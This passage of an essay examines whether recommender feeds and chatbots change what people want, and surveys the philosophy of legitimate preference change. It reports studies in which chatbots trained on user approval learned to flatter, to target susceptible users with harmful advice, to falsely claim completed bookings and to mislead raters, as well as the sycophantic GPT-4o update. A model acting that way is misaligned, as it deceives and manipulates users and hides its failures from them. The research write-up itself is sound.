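The researchers attribute changes in what was recommended to the system, and changes in the share of recommendations that people watched to the users. After the campaign, recommendations shifted most towards kinds of video that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds beforehand (p < .001). Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. The share of recommendations that people watched also rose in almost every category, but the size of the rise was not reliably related to how close a category was to celebrity content (p = .23). The researchers argue that if the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, this share would also have risen more in categories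 closer to celebrity content. They conclude that the system had mostly become better at matching videos to people.

This evidence is suggestive, but the two parts don't separate the system from the person as cleanly as the formula implies, because a system that learns from behaviour also responds to real changes in taste. If the reminders had given some users a new liking for celebrity videos, those users would have watched more of them, and the system would have recommended more. The shift in recommendations fits both explanations.

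The changes in the feed were also small. Celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.04% in the eight weeks after the campaign. Shifts this small seem unlikely to keep people up watching at night, so most of the effect would have to come from better recommendations within each category. That would explain why people watched a larger share of almost everything, but so would a greater willingness to watch whatever appeared. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully exclude a stronger attachment to the platform, but they consider it unlikely because live viewing did not rise. However, someone could grow more attached to short videos without caring for live broadcasts.

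Another argument is that the system should have learned most about users whose earlier feeds had a moderate amount of celebrity content, since there was already little uncertainty about the others. As this predicts, the estimated increase in celebrity recommendations was largest, at 1.71%, for the middle fifth of users and almost zero for the fifth who had received the most celebrity content. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this adds little evidence.

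Habit remains a serious possibility. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns instead of changing what they see. That counts against habit as the whole explanation, but the campaign may have both formed a habit and changed what people watched. Night use was still higher in the eighth week, when any increase in overall use had become too small to detect. We would expect this if some users had moved part of their viewing into the night. However, night use is only part of the total, so a 3.6% increase in it could easily be hidden by ordinary variation in daytime use.

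The increase in use does not show whether people were glad of it. The company had presented the campaign as an effort to help its users sleep, and a system that "matches" them better at 3 a.m. may be serving an impulse they do not endorse. As in the model of the party guest, engagement could have risen because the selected videos were better or because they were harder to stop watching.

### Why the experiments disagree

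The wider experimental record, reviewed by Barlacchi and colleagues, is mixed. Recommendations led individuals to explore more in some studies, but in others they narrowed what people chose or reduced the variety of music they listened to. Some news feeds increased polarisation, depending on readers' existing leanings and on how the feed worked. A large experiment that Guess and colleagues published in 2023 replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no short-term effects on political attitudes. Luo and colleagues list it among interventions that reduced use of a platform by roughly 20 to 50%. A change in the feed can therefore greatly alter engagement without measurably altering political opinions.

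That result is reassuring about politics but less informative about tastes, because adults' political views are usually much more settled than their liking for unfamiliar things. A feed might give someone an appetite for celebrity gossip or woodworking without changing her vote. To detect this, researchers would have to ask what she likes to watch as well as what she thinks of the parties.

Removing the algorithm for people who have used it for years also differs from introducing it to people who have not. If a feed slowly created a preference, a short period without the feed might not remove it, just as conditioned liking often persists after the pleasant photograph stops appearing. Both groups would then still have the preference at the end of the trial, and the researchers would correctly report no difference. This result would show that a few weeks of a different feed had little effect,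 but it would not rule out an effect from the earlier years of use.

Barlacchi and colleagues point out that experiments on real platforms are usually short and depend on the platforms' policies. Short trials may miss a slow effect. For example, a hypothetical feed that shifted a taste by 0.01 standard deviations a week would shift it by about 0.1 in ten weeks, which is easy to miss in a small sample, and by about 0.5 in a year, as much as in a typical conditioning experiment. Only a longer trial could show whether the effect kept growing or levelled off after, say, a month.

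Randomised experiments can also underestimate effects when the recommender learns from all users. If users in one group respond to a new kind of video, the shared model may start recommending it to the comparison group too, which shrinks the difference between the groups even though the effect on both is real. In the sleep campaign, only a tenth of users were eligible for the boost, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

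Longer and larger trials would still leave open the hardest question, whether the person changed or the system learned more about them. An experiment could answer it by varying the two separately. The company would show a new kind of video to a randomly chosen half of its users. Within each half, the recommender would learn from the responses of half the users during the trial, and the company would discard the responses of the rest. Afterwards, everyone would choose from the same menu of videos, selected without the recommender, and then return to their own feeds.

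If the new videos had changed people's preferences, those who saw them would choose differently from the menu than those who didn't, whether or not the system had learned from their responses. If the system had only learned more about existing preferences, both groups would choose alike, and engagement would rise only in the feeds that had used the new responses. A second menu some months later would show whether any change in taste had lasted, and asking people which videos they were glad to have seen would help to distinguish a new preference from an impulse.

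## Chatbots that learn from their users' approval

Chatbot users can often rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the company can keep training on these ratings without paying annotators. Training on users' approval might produce a chatbot that flatters, deceives or steers them. Whether conversations with a chatbot change what users think or want is a separate question, because a chatbot can flatter users without changing them, and one that learned nothing from their approval can still change their opinions.

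### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that training on approval can produce manipulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more answers like those rated thumbs up and fewer like those rated thumbs down.

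They tried four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to a drug, and approved of answers that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
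- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree with users' views, however extreme.

In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot gained approval by agreeing with what the user already wanted or believed. In the booking conversations, it gained approval by making the user believe something false or by talking her out of her plans. In the advice conversations, it was also rewarded for changing what the user chose to do, although Williams and colleagues concede that this part of the simulation was unrealistic.

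Not every user would reward harmful advice, so the researchers also varied the share of susceptible users in the therapy conversations. The chatbot could see a background description of each user. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating almost everyone else properly.

Some invented numbers show why a small minority can be enough. Suppose susceptible users give a thumbs up to 90% of encouraging answers and 20% of sensible ones, while everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are susceptible, these are the overall approval rates:

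| How the chatbot answers | Share of answers with a thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 88.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 90.0% |

Targeting raises overall approval because the chatbot loses no approval from the other 98% of users. A developer who watched only the overall figure would see it rise by 1.4 percentage points and would probably be pleased. Paid annotators are harder to target this way because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

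Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into each round, but the therapy chatbot stayed harmful even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from making bookings, which is harder to detect.

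Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) mostly failed to reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original. Safety training improved some chatbots' scores but not their behavior with susceptible users. A developer who read the chatbot's written reasoning might also miss the problem, because the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

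The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers had set up to approve of harmful answers. The results show that training can find and exploit such approval where it exists, but not how common it is. They also provide little evidence about slow influence over many conversations. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two.

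### Raters who approved of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested trained models on real people. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

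After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. They also accepted far more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general comparisons of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
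| Programming, two simple tests of the code | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple checks the students tended to run.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training program cut the stories so short that the model had too little text to answer roughly 86 to 88% of the reading questions. The reward model never received the stories, so it could not reward answers for being correct.

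Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three setups with the full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while its accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, it learned very little, but it also did not gain reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human judgements, so they have not shown that people would notice the corrected model's remaining errors.

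The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead raters. But users are often in a position like that of the reward model in the faulty setup, which wasn't given the story and so could reward an answer only for sounding right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a tax rule may be unable to check the answer, so her thumbs up may also depend on how convincing it sounds.

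Even if Wen and colleagues' results hold, they concern beliefs rather than preferences. The raters wanted correct answers throughout but misjudged which ones were correct. Their approval resembles the final reward described earlier, because they judged each answer after it had influenced what they believed.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clearest case from a real product is the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

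A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company scores answers with several reward signals during training, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

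Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest answer = 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering answer = 7(1 − w) + 9w = 7 + 2w

Training favours the flattering answer once w is above 0.2. A developer could therefore add a little user feedback without visible harm, then change which answer training favours by adding slightly more. OpenAI did not publish the weights it actually used.

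Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied heavily on users' approval, which the training had also rewarded.

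This is good evidence that approval can push a real chatbot towards sycophancy, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how sycophantic the update would have been without the thumbs data. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI's account doesn't include measurements of whether the update changed anyone's opinions or preferences during the few days it was in use.

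### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how sycophancy affects the people who receive it. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

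In the main experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm what people had done and another not to. On 7-point scales, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

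Training on these ratings would favour the flattering version. If users value their friendships, their approval would reward a chatbot that makes them less likely to mend one. Some users may have been in the right, though, since the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts. The experiment also had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the other chatbot making people reconsider.

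These results concern people's opinions of themselves and what they intended to do. The researchers asked people immediately after the conversation whether they would apologise, and did not check whether anyone did.

Reddit may also be a misleading standard for human advice, because its users are unusually argumentative. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison. They had people discuss the same decision with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The chatbot affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Both kinds of adviser almost never challenged a plan outright. People also rated the more sycophantic advisers as less manipulative, so such ratings would be a poor way to detect manipulation by flattery.

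Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the sycophancy in current chatbots comes from training on approval and how much from the ordinary text that models learn from first. In the remaining experiments, researchers chose or instructed chatbots to suit their purposes, and none trained a chatbot on the participants' own approval. These experiments can show how a conversation affects people, but not that a chatbot would learn to affect them that way in order to be liked.

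### Opinions that shifted

A writing assistant can influence people's opinions even when they haven't asked for its view. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, had people write about subjects such as the death penalty with autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one side. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, the opinions participants gave in a survey after writing had moved towards that side.

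Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. The suggestions also influenced people more than similar arguments presented as fixed text did.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the researchers think this happens because people in effect write the biased view themselves. That explanation fits the choice blindness experiments, in which people moved further towards a false survey answer if they had argued for it. It would also explain why the warnings failed, since a warning about the assistant gives people little reason to distrust a sentence that seems to be their own.

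Warnings can work in other tasks. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that stressing how often an AI system was wrong made people less likely to follow its incorrect medical recommendations or acquire its biases. The two sets of results may differ because these participants could, at least in principle, check a recommendation against a correct answer, while someone writing about the death penalty has nothing similar to check against.

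In other experiments, researchers told chatbots to persuade people openly. In December 2025, Vanguard carried an AFP report on two such studies of political persuasion, published in *Science* and *Nature*. Before the 2024 US election, chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. About one in ten participants in those two countries, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed which candidate or party they said they would vote for.

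A voting intention is a stated preference between options, so these results are closer to preference change than shifts in policy opinion are. But they still come from survey answers, and David Rand, a senior author of the papers, pointed out that intentions are not votes. In follow-ups a month later, about half of the persuasive effect remained in Britain and about a third in the United States.

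Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer and compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader by text, then rated it again. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points, and the chatbots shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

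The chatbots seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Supplying information works differently from conditioning or mere exposure, and it can change opinions that people already hold. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with a chatbot.

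Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months (median 10). Among those who replied, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Participants who had only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to give shifted answers months later, so some opinions probably did change.

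If half of an effect disappeared every month, only about 0.1% would remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 15% remained, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 26%. The studies used different issues and chatbots, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the shift fades early and a small part can last. We also can't infer much from a single conversation about someone who talks to the same chatbot every day. Repeated conversations might keep renewing the shift, or people might become bored or wary.

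### Two experiments on donations

Results are less consistent when researchers measure what people do with money. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,888 people talk with a chatbot, talk with a professional fundraiser from a British canvassing firm, or have a conversation about something unrelated. Each person could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, and the chatbot by 21.3 pence.

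Maier and colleagues asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. On average, people gave £25.8 after discussing the decision with a chatbot, £28.3 after talking to another participant, and £30.4 after receiving no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but people found the chatbot's advice much more convincing than the human advice.

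The second experiment's much smaller size doesn't explain the disagreement. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's effect on donations compared with no advice, calculated from the published test result, runs from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. An effect as large as the one on the £1 bonus, about a fifth of the money available, would have raised donations by roughly £21, well outside that interval. The result is consistent with the advice having made people somewhat less generous.

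The designs differ in several other ways:

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Maier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Claude Opus 4.6 | ChatGPT-5.5 |
| Chatbot's instructions | Raise donations by explaining what a gift achieves | Discuss the decision, with no side to argue for |
| Human partners | Professional fundraisers | Other participants |
| Money at stake | A £1 bonus | A chance of winning £97 |
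| Question before the conversation | How willing people were to donate | How much they would donate |
| Control group | A conversation about something unrelated | No conversation |

The instructions are probably the most important difference. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the fundraisers were trying to raise money, and both succeeded. The chatbot and the human advisers in the second experiment didn't have that goal, and neither had a detectable effect. The amounts may matter too, since £1 is easy to give away. Naming a sum before the conversation could also have made people reluctant to change it. Researchers could test whether the instructions matter by repeating one of the experiments and changing only whether the chatbot is told to persuade.

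Both experiments measured behaviour, which shows a preference only indirectly. Someone who gives 60 pence after a moving conversation may have come to care more about the charity, or may have felt awkward about refusing. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, and by then neither the chatbot nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. If the first donations came from a new preference, it had probably faded.

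The advice experiment also suggests what a chatbot trained on approval might do when nobody tells it to persuade. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested a donation, it suggested an average of £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. Maier and colleagues attribute the lower amount to the chatbot accommodating the views of the person it was talking to.

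A chatbot that agrees with users in this way wins their approval without needing to change their preferences. Its agreement may also keep people from changing their minds when they otherwise would. For example, someone who might have apologised after a quarrel may decide not to if the chatbot tells her she did nothing wrong. This still counts as influence under the definition that compares a person with how she would have developed on her own, but a developer who looked only for changes in users' preferences would miss it.

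## When a change of preference is legitimate

Under the inaction baseline, a chatbot that talks someone out of an apology and a teacher who gets a bored pupil to love reading have both influenced a person. Most people would object to the chatbot's influence but be grateful for the teacher's. Some philosophers say that a change of preference is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the person ended up preferring, but they disagree about which ways are acceptable.

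### The objection that every preference has a cause

The woman with the woodworking videos may owe her taste to an app, but her neighbour may owe his to a father with a workshop. Nobody chooses the family, language or advertisements that first shape what they want. This suggests an argument:

1. Every preference has causes outside the person, such as upbringing, culture and advertising.
2. If outside causes discredited a preference, nobody would have a preference worth respecting.
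3. People do have some preferences worth respecting.

Therefore, having outside causes does not by itself discredit a preference.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) notes that most contemporary liberals accept that people can't be the sole authors of their ends. Someone may choose some of her ends, but she chooses them on the basis of others, which eventually come from family, friends, society or the media. This argument refutes the idea that a preference is suspect merely because conditioning produced it.

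The app's influence may be worse than the father's even though every preference has causes. Every belief has causes too, but it matters whether someone thinks it is raining because she looked outside or because a hypnotist told her so. Some influences give a person something to judge, as when the neighbour tries a chisel and finds that he enjoys it. Others bypass the person's judgement, as a subliminal message does, or overwhelm it, as threats or exhaustion do.

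It is harder to say exactly what makes an influence objectionable. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the fault is covertness, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference and so has not decided for herself what to want. Colburn rejects two more obvious answers. One is that the preference has a cause, but deliberate choices have causes too. The other is that the preference arose unconsciously, but hunger and tiredness also create preferences without any decision.

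This standard is hard to apply to the conditioning experiments. The students who chose patterns that had been paired with food didn't know why they preferred them, but nobody told them the cause to see whether the preference would survive. Warnings did not stop the biased autocomplete suggestions from shifting opinions, but someone can know that an assistant is biased without believing that it changed her mind.

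### The same payoffs with opposite verdicts

A developer may not be able to avoid the question of where a preference came from by looking only at how much each outcome is worth to the person. Bob, in the earlier example, objects to conspiracy theories until a system converts him. Suppose that Tom finds jazz tedious until a music service plays it to him so much that he loves it. Tom could rate jazz just as Bob rates conspiracy theories, at −100 before the change and +100 after it, yet many people would object to what happened to Bob and be pleased for Tom.

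Carroll and colleagues draw a general conclusion from a similar pair of cases, Bob and the user of the AI personal trainer. Any rule that uses only the ratings and how the system's actions change them will select the same action in both cases. If influence is right in one case and wrong in the other, every such rule will get at least one of them wrong, however it adds up the ratings. A developer could write separate rules for conspiracy theories and exercise, but a social media feed may affect someone's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

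One reply is that the numbers omit how Bob feels about becoming a conspiracy theorist, which the model could include separately from how he feels about the videos. Carroll and colleagues accept that this might help, but their model can't represent it directly, and somebody would have to find out how Bob feels. Once converted, he might be as glad of the change as Tom is.

Another reply is that conspiracy theories are usually false, whereas a taste for jazz can't be false. This probably explains much of the difference in people's reactions, but false beliefs aren't always the problem. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the AI researcher Nora Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to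 make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, so the objection to Elsa's change must concern how it happened.

### Asking the person before or after

One test of whether a change of preference is legitimate is whether the person approves of it beforehand. This test would rule out some changes that people come to treasure. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who is happy with close friends and volunteer work and would rather not adopt a child. This person knows that adopting would change these priorities, but does not endorse the change in advance. If prior approval were necessary, nobody could legitimately come to love a child they had not wanted. Prior approval isn't sufficient either, since someone can want to become a poet but hate the life once they have it.

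The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test for nudges based on approval afterwards. A nudge steers people by changing how their options are presented, as when a cafeteria lists healthy food first. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no errors in reasoning. These ideal conditions offer some protection against deception, because Bob might regret his conversion if he learned that the theories were false.

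They do not help when the nudge changes what the person values. Sunstein himself later raised this problem, together with the philosopher L. A. Paul. In Pettigrew's version, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child. When the new parent learns of the methods, they are glad of them, because nothing matters more to them than this child. More evidence would not change that judgement, so the campaign passes the test.

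Pettigrew adapts another counterexample from Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and will not wish she had had a different, healthier one. She can therefore predict she will be glad she did not wait, but this is a poor reason for not waiting.

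### Preferences about preferences

People can also have preferences about what they prefer. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that someone acts freely when the desire she acts on is the one she wants to act on. This explains impulses well. If the woman with the video app can't resist videos of workshop accidents but wishes she could, her clicks on them don't show what she wants to want.

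The test works less well when the influence has also shaped the higher-order preference. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of this reluctance because it is disobedient. By Frankfurt's standard, the reluctance is not really her own. Friedman argues that the woman may be more autonomous if she acts on it and revises her ideal of obedience.

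The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that checking a preference against a second-order one leads to a regress. If oppression or manipulation can corrupt the second-order preference, then it needs checking against a third-order one, which needs checking in turn. "Identifying" with a desire is also ambiguous. An addict can identify with her addiction if that only means admitting that the desire is part of her. If it means approving of the desire, people fail to identify with many traits that are plainly their own.

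Higher-order preferences can change along with the preferences they are supposed to judge. Pettigrew points out that someone without children may prefer to remain a person who puts friends first, but after becoming a parent may prefer to be one who puts the child first. Asking which preferences the person would rather have therefore gives different answers before and after they become a parent.

Conditional preferences may be more useful. Someone may want to change her mind about a policy if she hears a good argument, but not if she sees a slogan two hundred times. She can hold this preference without knowing what she will end up believing, because it concerns only how her mind changes. But it would not protect her from a system that taught her to mistake slogans for arguments.

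### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to describe adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously in response to what they believe they can't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* applies the idea to preferences that people unconsciously fit to oppressive social conditions. A woman whose society bars her from university may sincerely say she never wanted to go. A survey would record her as satisfied, and nothing in her answers would lead a system trained on them to offer her courses.

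But adapting to a constraint can be sensible. Suppose a pianist injures her hand, accepts that she won't perform again, and deliberately cultivates a love of teaching. Elster calls this character planning and does not consider it a threat to autonomy. Like the fox, she changes what she wants because of what she can't have, so a test that rejected every such change would reject hers too.

Elster tried to separate the two by saying that drives produce adaptive preferences, while higher-order preferences guide character planning. Friedman's example counts against this too, because the wife's higher-order wish for obedience may suppress her reluctance without her noticing. Colburn argues that the better test is whether the influence is covert. The fox can't acknowledge to himself that he dislikes the grapes only because they are out of reach, whereas the pianist can explain why she took up teaching.

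A feed controls much of what its users see, so it could produce something close to sour grapes. If the video app stops offering cookery videos, the woman may stop wanting them. This would not quite be Elster's case, since she may forget the videos without ever thinking about whether they are available. Her clicks would look the same whether she had forgotten them or lost interest.

### Histories that a person could accept

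The philosopher John Christman proposed judging a preference by its history. Roughly, a preference is someone's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired. This test is better than asking whether she is glad of the result. The parent in Pettigrew's story is glad to have the child but might have resisted the emotional blackmail if its purpose had been clear at the time.

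Friedman's obedient wife remains a problem for Christman's view. She may look back on her upbringing and find nothing to resist, because it taught her to admire obedience. Christman could reply that the upbringing impaired her ability to reflect, but then he needs a separate account of which upbringings do that. A counterexample in the other direction is someone who loves the violin after years of lessons he fought at every stage, and who still thinks his parents were wrong to force him. It seems odd to conclude that his love of the violin isn't really his.

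The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for a change in values that the person helps bring about. An aspirant tries to acquire a value that she can't yet fully appreciate. Her reasons are what Callard calls proleptic, meaning that they rest on an indirect and incomplete grasp of something good. Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something in jazz is a reason of this kind. Callard's account explains how it can be rational to work towards a value one doesn't hold yet, even though doing so seems irrational by one's old preferences alone.

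It would be too strict to require aspiration for every legitimate change. Someone may move to a city for work and slowly grow fond of it without having expected to. Aspiration also wouldn't be enough to make a change legitimate unless there is really something good to grasp. A man drawn into conspiracy theories may also begin with a feeling that there is something important he does not yet see. His search may feel to him just as Daniel's does to Daniel, so an observer would need to judge what he is searching for.

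### Choosing for later selves

Under each test so far, one point of view has authority, such as the person's before or after the change. Paul's work on transformative experiences explains why it is hard to choose between them. Becoming a parent, emigrating or falling seriously ill can change a person's core values. Under decision theory, she should pick the option she most prefers, but her preferences depend on which option she picks. The philosopher Derek Parfit had already questioned whether someone's present self should have full authority over later selves, who may have little in common with her psychologically.

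Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times and to let the present self choose on behalf of them all. Each self assigns a value to each possible life. The present self weights these values and adds them up:

value of a life = sum of (weight of each self × value of that life to that self)

The weights sum to 1. The present self should normally give some weight to every past and future self, but she may ignore one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices for her may deserve extra weight. She may give less weight to a future self she barely recognises as herself.

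To keep the arithmetic simple, Pettigrew uses only one present and one future self. Someone considering adoption values the two possible lives as follows:

| Self | Life as a parent | Life without children |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 12 |
| Later, having adopted | 128 | 4 |
| Later, not having adopted | 8 | 12 |

Suppose the present self has a weight of ¾ and the later self ¼. Adopting is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, while remaining without children is worth 12. Adopting has the higher value even though the present self, on its own, prefers not to adopt. This would reverse only if the later self's weight were below 1/30.

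The method also handles a case where requiring approval both before and after the change fails. Suppose someone now values parenthood at 128 and life without children at 120, but after adopting would value them at 12 and 8. This person prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting leads to a life they will value very little. With the same weights, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for remaining childless.

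Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if the weighted values favour it both before and after the change. In the first example, this would let a government nudge someone into adopting, though he had earlier said that such a nudge seemed illegitimate. How the nudge works also doesn't affect the weighted values unless the person cares about that.

Another weakness appears if we use Bob's ratings as the values of the two lives. With weights of ¾ and ¼, conversion is worth ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. But if the system could make him so fanatical that his later rating was +1,000, conversion would be worth 175. A system that can influence how strongly later selves feel can therefore pass the test by making them enthusiastic enough, and real-time reward has the same flaw.

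Many people have never thought about how much weight to give their later selves. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge such a person only if it has strong evidence of how she would set the weights if she considered them. Without that evidence, the government would be shaping her ends itself, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He objects because the government has great power over her life, not because others help shape her ends, which happens to everyone.

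This answers the defender of the app better than any claim about causes. A father with a workshop influences a child or two, who will also meet other adults with other tastes. But a company whose feed reaches hundreds of millions of people could move a whole population's preferences in the same direction, even if each person's change looked as innocent as the neighbour's.

### What a system would have to observe

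Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement means that locking in people's current values is not a safe default. She provisionally judges legitimacy by self-determination, which includes how far the person can slow, stop or redirect the change while it is happening. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, whereas the cult set out to destroy Elsa's ability to leave.

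Ammann's third case, the one most like the woodworking videos, is Finley, who had no view about jazz until a recommender system started suggesting videos about it. Within weeks, Finley was obsessed. Finley did not seek the change, and the company's interest in engagement probably shaped the recommendations more than any concern for Finley did. But nobody coerced Finley the way the cult coerced Elsa. Ammann regards the case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, which seems right.

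Being able to stop a change partway can't be strictly necessary for it to be legitimate, because some worthwhile changes are dangerous to abandon halfway. Someone withdrawing from alcohol may reasonably ask a clinic to keep her there even if she later begs to leave. Requiring that people be able to stop would also rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful overnight, and some people would reject the requirement for that reason.

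To apply any of these tests, a system would need information that clicks and thumbs up do not contain:

| Test | What the system would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | What she thought of the possible change before the influence began |
| Approval afterwards | How she would judge it with all the evidence and no errors in reasoning |
| Higher-order preferences | What she wants to want, and whether the influence changed that too |
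| No sour grapes | Which options she thought were closed to her, and whether this explains what she wants |
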